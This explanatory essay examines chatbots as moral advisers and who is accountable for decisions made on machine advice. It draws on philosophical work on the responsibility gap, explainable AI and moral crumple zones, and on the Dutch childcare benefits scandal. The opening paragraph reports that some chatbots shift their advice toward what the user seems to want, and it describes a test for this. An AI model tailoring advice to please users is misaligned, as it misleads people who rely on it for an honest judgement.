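If the daughter suspects her own motives, she might consult a chatbot because it has nothing to gain from her father's move. But some models shift their advice towards what the user seems to want, so its advice may reflect her own bias. She can test for this by describing the same facts again as if she were a brother who wants their father to stay at home. If the advice changes, she should not rely on it.

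Someone seeking moral advice has less evidence about a chatbot's record than about a friend's. She may have seen how the friend cared for her own mother, and whether the friend later regretted it. Nobody follows up on most of the advice that chatbots give, and companies often replace the models. Landes and colleagues cite a study by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. If McGrath is right, such ratings show that people approve of the advice, but they are not an independent check on it.

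When millions of people ask the same chatbot, their agreement also becomes weaker evidence. Suppose the daughter asks 11 friends, who each judge independently and have a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 75% of the time. If all 11 repeat the advice of one chatbot that is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, though she may think she has heard 11 separate opinions. McGrath thinks that people improve their moral judgement partly by comparing it with other people's, and this would become harder if everyone had the same adviser.

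These problems matter less if the daughter considers the chatbot's reasons and ignores its verdict. As Landes and colleagues argue, a good reason can come from a source she does not trust. If the chatbot suggests that her father was afraid of loneliness when he asked for the promise, she can ask him.

This works only for reasons she can assess. If the chatbot's reason is that people live longer when they move after a second fall, she has to check the claim or trust it. Good reasons may also mislead her if they are all on one side, because she cannot weigh a consideration that she hasn't thought of and the chatbot hasn't mentioned.

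### Three kinds of adviser

How much the daughter needs to know about an adviser depends on what it does for her. The table shows how three designs might respond.

| Design | Possible response | What she needs to know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives verdicts | Move him into a care home. | How often its moral verdicts are right |
| Applies her own values | If his independence matters most to you, hire a live-in carer. The care home ranks last. | The facts it used, how it got from her values to the ranking, and any limits its makers set |
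| Asks questions | What exactly did you promise, and what was he afraid of? | Whether its choice of questions favours one answer |

*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) discusses proposals for machines that would make moral decisions for people or correct the ones they make. Supporters hope that machines would be more consistent and less selfish than people. A system that gives only verdicts still needs transparency, because the daughter would have nothing to go on except its reliability, which nobody can establish for a question like hers.

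*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes an adviser that works from the user's own values. For example, someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin go. The adviser would find out and recommend a bin. Its advice would always have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". If users could not state their principles, it would ask what they think is right in various situations and work out rules from the answers. It could also rank several options by how well they fit the user's principles.

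This partly avoids McGrath's problem, because the daughter can judge whether a recommendation fits her values even if nobody can prove that her values are correct. But Giubilini and Savulescu also want moral experts to set basic limits, such as a ban on advice to kill or steal. Few people would dispute those two limits, but more detailed ones would again raise the question of who counts as an expert.

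Lara mainly objects that users can accept the result without understanding how it follows from their values, so they are unlikely to get better at moral decisions. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values often change and that people do not always recognise their own values. Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to help people recognise them. For example, the daughter might rank her father's independence first and learn that she would have to give up her job. She could then accept this, or realise that his independence matters less to her than she had thought. She would learn more if the adviser showed her which value led to each part of the ranking.

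In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) prefer an assistant that questions users and leaves the decision to them. It would check their facts, concepts and logic, and tell them how the main ethical theories approach the issue. It could also monitor their physical and mental state, and might warn the daughter that she is deciding after four hours' sleep. Lara's later version also encourages users to imagine how others think and feel, so it might ask her to describe the move from her father's point of view.

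This assistant gives no verdict, so she does not have to trust one. Lara wants it to be neutral about moral values and strict only about good reasoning, but its questions can still influence people. Ten questions about falls and one about loneliness would make the care home look better. According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to assess whether a judgement is ethically plausible, which is hard to do without some view of what is right.

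Lara admits that constant questioning may discourage people. It may also not help someone in Susan's position, since a biased person can find a biased answer to every question. For the care home decision, the best adviser would probably combine the two designs by asking questions first, then ranking the options and showing how the ranking follows from the daughter's answers. An unexplained verdict would be useful mainly for prompting her to think again if it differed from her own.

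### Losing or gaining moral skill

Shannon Vallor and others worry about deskilling, in which people who let machines judge for them become worse at judging. Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, makes a related argument from virtue ethics, which focuses on a person's character:

- Opaque AI suits users who do not care about understanding the decisions that affect their lives.
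- People who do not care about understanding those decisions do not realise their moral capacity.
- So opaque AI suits users who do not realise their moral capacity, and is inappropriate for those who want to.

Khalili supports the first premise by arguing that a technology works reliably only if the people around it behave in suitable ways. For example, an opaque hiring system runs smoothly while everyone accepts its results, and anyone who keeps asking for reasons gets in the way. He bases the second premise on what Vallor calls moral perspective, the disposition to notice what matters morally and see how it fits into the whole situation. He argues that people cannot practise other virtues, such as justice and honesty, without it.

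The second premise is plausible, but the first is too weak for Khalili's argument, because a tool can suit careless people without making anyone careless. The daughter could use an opaque model to estimate the risk of another fall and still think hard about her promise. Khalili believes that efficient machines encourage people to hand over their reasoning, but he gives no measurements to support this claim about human behaviour.

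He objects to opaque AI only in decisions where understanding matters morally. Even then, users need only a plain account of what the advice depends on and what it would mean for their lives, without having to follow the computation. He imagines a dating service that gives a couple three questions to consider, including whether they have a realistic plan to grow together. The couple can then accept the advice, reject it or follow part of it, using their own judgement.

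Explanations of this kind might even build skill. Sliwa compares recognising unfairness to reading an X-ray, which trainees learn partly by asking an experienced colleague about difficult images. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it involves cooperation rather than simple deference. Both ideas are compatible with Hills's view that understanding takes practice, provided that the learner does some of the work, since a trainee who only copied the colleague's diagnoses would learn much less.

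There is little direct evidence that advice from machines makes people's moral judgement either worse or better. Landes and colleagues mention deskilling as a danger but did not measure it. They found that good reasons made advice no more persuasive, which suggests that people often get little practice at weighing reasons, but doesn't show that their judgement gets worse. They also cite a study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, an effect that had not changed significantly two months later. So a conversation with a machine can have lasting effects, at least on factual beliefs. But the study did not test whether people had become better at judging new claims by themselves, and Lara supports the Socratic assistant with arguments rather than a trial.

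The daughter can protect herself against the possible loss with little effort by writing down what she thinks she should do, and why, before she opens the chatbot. She will then have practised making the judgement herself, and she can see whether the chatbot gives her a reason she had missed or only a different verdict.

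## Who is accountable for a decision made with a machine's advice?

If the daughter moves her father into a care home on a chatbot's advice, he will expect her to explain the decision, because she made it. In an organisation, it is harder to tell who should be accountable. The kidney patient with the wrong dialysis date lost his place because a clerk mistyped the date, a developer built a ranker that did not check it, a hospital bought the ranker, and a doctor approved the ranking in good faith.

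### Blame, liability and the duty to answer

The patient may want someone to blame, someone to compensate him, and someone to tell him what happened and put it right, and these may be different people. People deserve blame only if they did something wrong and have no good excuse. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or accept a penalty, and it does not always require fault. The law can make the registered keeper of a car pay for damage, for instance, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Accountability is a duty to answer for decisions and bear the consequences, which an identifiable person or body holds before anything goes wrong.

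The hospital could therefore owe the patient compensation and an explanation even if nobody there deserves blame. Most of the philosophical debate is about blame, although writers often call it responsibility or accountability.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have traditionally held people responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it, including the ability to choose differently, and knew the relevant facts or could have found them out. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive and a sandstorm blocks the view, so nobody would hold the technician responsible if the vehicle fell into a hole.

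With ordinary machines, someone usually meets both conditions. People know how a candle behaves, so a person who burns down a house with one is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect it.

Matthias thinks this arrangement fails for machines that learn. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. His argument is roughly this:

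- People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
- Nobody can predict or control some learning machines well enough.
- So nobody is responsible for what those machines do.

He calls this the responsibility gap, and he doubts that society will close it by giving up such machines.

The second premise is most plausible for machines that keep learning while people use them. If the kidney ranker has stopped learning, a hospital can test the exact version it will use. The hospital still cannot predict each mistake, but it can estimate how common some kinds of mistake are. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. That reply is fair when deciding whom to blame for the error, but weaker when deciding who should answer for it. A lift company that expects a few trips to go badly can keep someone on call for stranded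 passengers, and it should answer for the failure if nobody comes. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he does not consider that liability and accountability might remain even when nobody can be blamed.

A doctor who uses decision support seems to have control over the decision, because they can reject the machine's ranking. It is less clear that they have the knowledge needed to be accountable for it.

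### The case for giving reasons to the person who decides

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that explanations are often the best way to close the gap:

1. When a decision seriously wrongs people, they should be able to blame someone who deserves it.
2. The people who built or bought the system often do not deserve it, because none of them could have foreseen this particular wrong.
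3. So a person often needs to make the final decision and be directly responsible for it.
4. People are directly responsible for a wrong only if they are in a position to know that they are committing it.
5. Someone who relies on a system's advice is often in that position only if they can find out why the system gave it.
6. Explanations in terms of reasons are the best way to tell them, because people already use reasons to settle disagreements.

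In the main example, a manager named Herbert uses a hiring system that recommends rejecting April because she is a Black woman. If nobody is to blame, April is in the same position as the victim of a natural disaster, which seems wrong when people built, bought and used the system. Herbert will probably also take more care if others can blame him. The developers may have a good excuse, since this could be the least biased system anyone was able to build.

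Herbert knows that he is rejecting April. But if he has good grounds to trust the system and cannot see why it ranked her low, he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. On this view, he is responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination.

### When Herbert and the system disagree

Suppose Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, but the system has left her out of its own. She has more relevant experience than most applicants, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons to choose her. The system might be biased, or it might have found that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Because Herbert cannot tell which is true, Baum and colleagues think his choice will be arbitrary whether he keeps or drops her.

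An explanation could show Herbert why his judgment differs from the system's recommendation. If the system has recorded too little work experience for April, the difference is about a fact, and Herbert can check her CV. If the system treats her strengths as a sign that she will leave, the difference is about the significance of the same facts, and Herbert can consider how much an early departure would matter in this post.

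The explanation has to identify the information that actually led to the recommendation, so that Herbert can judge whether it contains good reasons. It also has to show what part each piece played. In another version of the case, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, so the system stops counting Yale in April's favour and also counts the bribe against her. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about Yale but thinks that a rich and well-connected family would be useful to the company. A counterfactual would show him only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, not whether the bribe had cancelled the value of her degree, counted against her character, or both.

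Baum and colleagues argue that unexplained advice is pointless when it agrees with Herbert and leaves him unable to decide responsibly when it disagrees. The second claim is too strong, because a record of past disagreements could also guide him. If independent reviewers had examined 100 of them and sided with the system in 70, Herbert would have a good reason to follow it even without an explanation. He still could not tell whether the system was wrong about April, or whether her race had lowered her rank. So he may need an explanation to know whether he is wronging her.

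### False reasons, little time and automatic approval

The argument depends on faithful explanations, and Baum and colleagues rule out invented ones. But they suggest producing explanations by approximating a complex system with a simpler one, as LIME does, and such approximations can mislead. If Herbert were told that April ranked low because she was likely to leave soon, when in fact her race had lowered her rank, he would be worse off than with no explanation, because he would have less reason to be suspicious. Even a faithful explanation might list only her college, hobbies and postcode. Herbert might realise that the college is historically Black, but another manager might not.

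Lack of time is also a problem. Baum and colleagues accept that it may be right to leave a responsibility gap open when a machine performs much better than people and there is no time to explain, as when a driverless car is about to crash. A doctor deciding on a donated kidney has more time, but one who gets the call at night may be able to check only one or two reasons.

Many users may also approve whatever the system recommends, and the experiments on moral advice suggest that adding reasons often makes little difference. The fourth premise requires only that people are *in a position* to know, so someone who never opens the explanation can still be to blame for a wrong it would have revealed. This is fair to a manager who had all afternoon to read it, but unfair to an official who has to clear 200 files in an eight-hour day and has less than two and a half minutes for each.

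Explanations can increase the blame that falls on the person who decides. An employer could attach an explanation to every machine recommendation, leave employees no time to read it, and later blame them for missing a mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the people who operate automated systems can end up blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Elish compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the blame they absorb protects the technology at their expense.

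One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers mainly blamed human error. But the pipe whose blockage started the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to an account that leaves out the designers, managers and regulators.

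Her case partly supports Baum and colleagues. The operators made bad decisions because they had bad information, and a good explanation can help in the same way as a good gauge. But an explanation supplies only knowledge. A doctor may understand why the ranker is wrong and still have little control, for instance if every override needs two signatures and counts against the doctor at the next review. Explaining the recommendation would then remove the doctor's excuse of ignorance without giving the doctor more control.

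### Responsibility higher up

The alternative is to place most of the responsibility on the institutions that choose, test and monitor a system. A hospital, unlike its doctors, can refuse to buy the ranker, change the doctors' workload or switch the ranker off. It can also find out whether the ranker puts one group lower across thousands of cases, which no single doctor could do.

Baum and colleagues agree that companies can share responsibility, but doubt that this is enough. When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to establish who did what, and easy for an organisation to hide it. This is a serious worry about blame, but less so about accountability, because the hospital can name the person who will answer for the ranker before anyone uses it. The hospital owes the patient an answer even if it did not foresee the mistyped date.

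The doctor would still be responsible for anything a careful doctor would have noticed. If the patient had mentioned during an appointment that he had been on dialysis for five years, the doctor should have questioned the two years recorded in the file.

### How people share out responsibility

Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, tested whom people hold responsible. Their 428 participants played drone operators in a simulation. Some had to shoot down a terrorist's drone where it would kill the fewest people, and others had to deliver gas masks where they would save the most. For example, one option had an 83% chance of killing 34 people and another had a 51% chance of killing 87. Each participant worked with a human expert on one mission and an AI expert on the other. The expert either advised them or made a choice they could veto, and they had 30 seconds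 to respond.

Afterwards, they rated how morally responsible each party was for the harm, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

| Party | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Human expert | 4.39 |
| Seller of the AI | 3.81 |
| Programmer of the AI | 3.69 |
| AI | 2.64 |

Participants held the AI much less responsible than the human expert, and assigned some responsibility to the people who made and sold the AI. They considered themselves equally responsible whether the expert was a human or an AI. Whether the expert gave advice or made the choice had almost no effect on the ratings, except for a small effect on the programmer's.

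The participants' view of themselves is not surprising, since the instructions said they were ultimately responsible. The questions also left out the organisation that ran the missions, so the study cannot show whether people would have blamed it more than the programmer or the operator. These ratings are evidence of how people assign responsibility, which may not be how they should assign it. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a person with little autonomy could become a scapegoat for what an AI proposes, a concern close to Elish's.

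### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of families' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and reclaims any excess later. According to a letter to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications, the tax authorities used a risk classification model from April 2013 to November 2019 to select childcare and rent benefit claims for officials to check.

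Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked. Its developers compared correct past claims with incorrect ones. The model then gave each new claim points for several dozen risk factors and sent the claims with the highest totals to an official. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The magazine LINDA. reported that low income was another from at least March 2016.

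The official did not learn why a claim had scored highly. Formally, people were still in charge, because the model never ruled on anyone's entitlement. Officiële bekendmakingen records that staff always did so. Accounts differ on what happened to payments during the check. Amnesty International reports that selection immediately suspended a family's payments. A later report from the Dutch Senate, Eerste Kamer (2024), states that new claims had to wait but existing benefits continued at the old rate.

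After a check, the authorities could reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature. They treated anyone labelled a fraudster who owed more than €3,000 as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

The government then took political accountability and the state took on financial liability, but it remained unclear which individuals were to blame. A parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented in December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned the next month. The state promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. But Amnesty International also cites an article in the newspaper *Trouw*, which reported that prosecutors would not open a criminal investigation into the tax authorities.

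An official who saw an explanation showing that a claim had gained points because the applicant was not Dutch could have objected years earlier. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, as Officiële bekendmakingen reports. The argument of Baum and colleagues is strongest in cases like this.

Explanations of single cases would have revealed less about the model's other faults. About 79,000 people went through manual checks between 2014 and 2019. They tended to score highly on many factors at once, so changing one factor would probably not have taken a person out of the highest-risk group, according to an analysis in Officiële bekendmakingen. Officiële bekendmakingen also describes how large differences between the people selected and recipients as a whole became visible only when analysts looked at the 1,000 highest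 scores from one month in 2019. Only 23% of the people selected had a partner, compared with 86% of all recipients, according to its *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. An official who read "no partner" in one explanation could not have known that the model was mostly selecting single people.

Explaining the model also would not have softened the repayment rules or removed the pressure on the authorities to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection. Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. They could have explained that decision fully, and it would still have been wrong.

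### What accountability needs in practice

An organisation first has to name who decides. The hospital needs one person to answer for each kidney offer, probably the transplant doctor, and a more senior person to answer for the decision to use the ranker. Otherwise the doctor will get the blame for faults that only the hospital could have found.

Accountability also needs records. Dutch officials can no longer retrieve the model's scores on each factor for 2014, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, so people selected that year may never find out why. For each offer, the hospital should keep the version of the ranker, the data it used, the ranking, any explanation the doctor saw, and the doctor's decision.

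The doctor must have the power to override the ranker, with enough time to use it and no penalty for using it in good faith. The hospital can check whether this power is real. If doctors accepted all of the last 1,000 recommendations and a review finds that 30 were plainly wrong, the doctors have merely been approving whatever the ranker recommends.

Audits should start before the system affects anyone. The Dutch benefits office did not adopt its assessment of the model's privacy risks until March 2021, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, eight months after it had permanently stopped using the model.

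Finally, people need redress. The hospital should correct the patient's date, restore his place on the list and look for other patients with the same kind of error. Redress also has to make up for the actual wrong. Amnesty International criticises the Dutch scheme because its fixed payments did not compensate anyone for the discrimination itself, and because some families faced years of waiting.

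Article 14 of the EU AI Act will turn part of this into law. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the temptation to rely on the system too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

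The EU has postponed these duties, along with other high-risk rules, until at least December 2027. Until then, people in the EU depend largely on the GDPR's safeguards for fully automated decisions. The Dutch data protection authority has advised that selecting someone for a check does not automatically count as a fully automated decision, according to *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, a study of how Dutch public bodies use automated risk-selection tools.

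Even when Article 14 applies, it will not require a system to give reasons for each recommendation. An official could have the legally required training and authority to reject a high risk score and still not know whether the applicant's nationality had raised the score.
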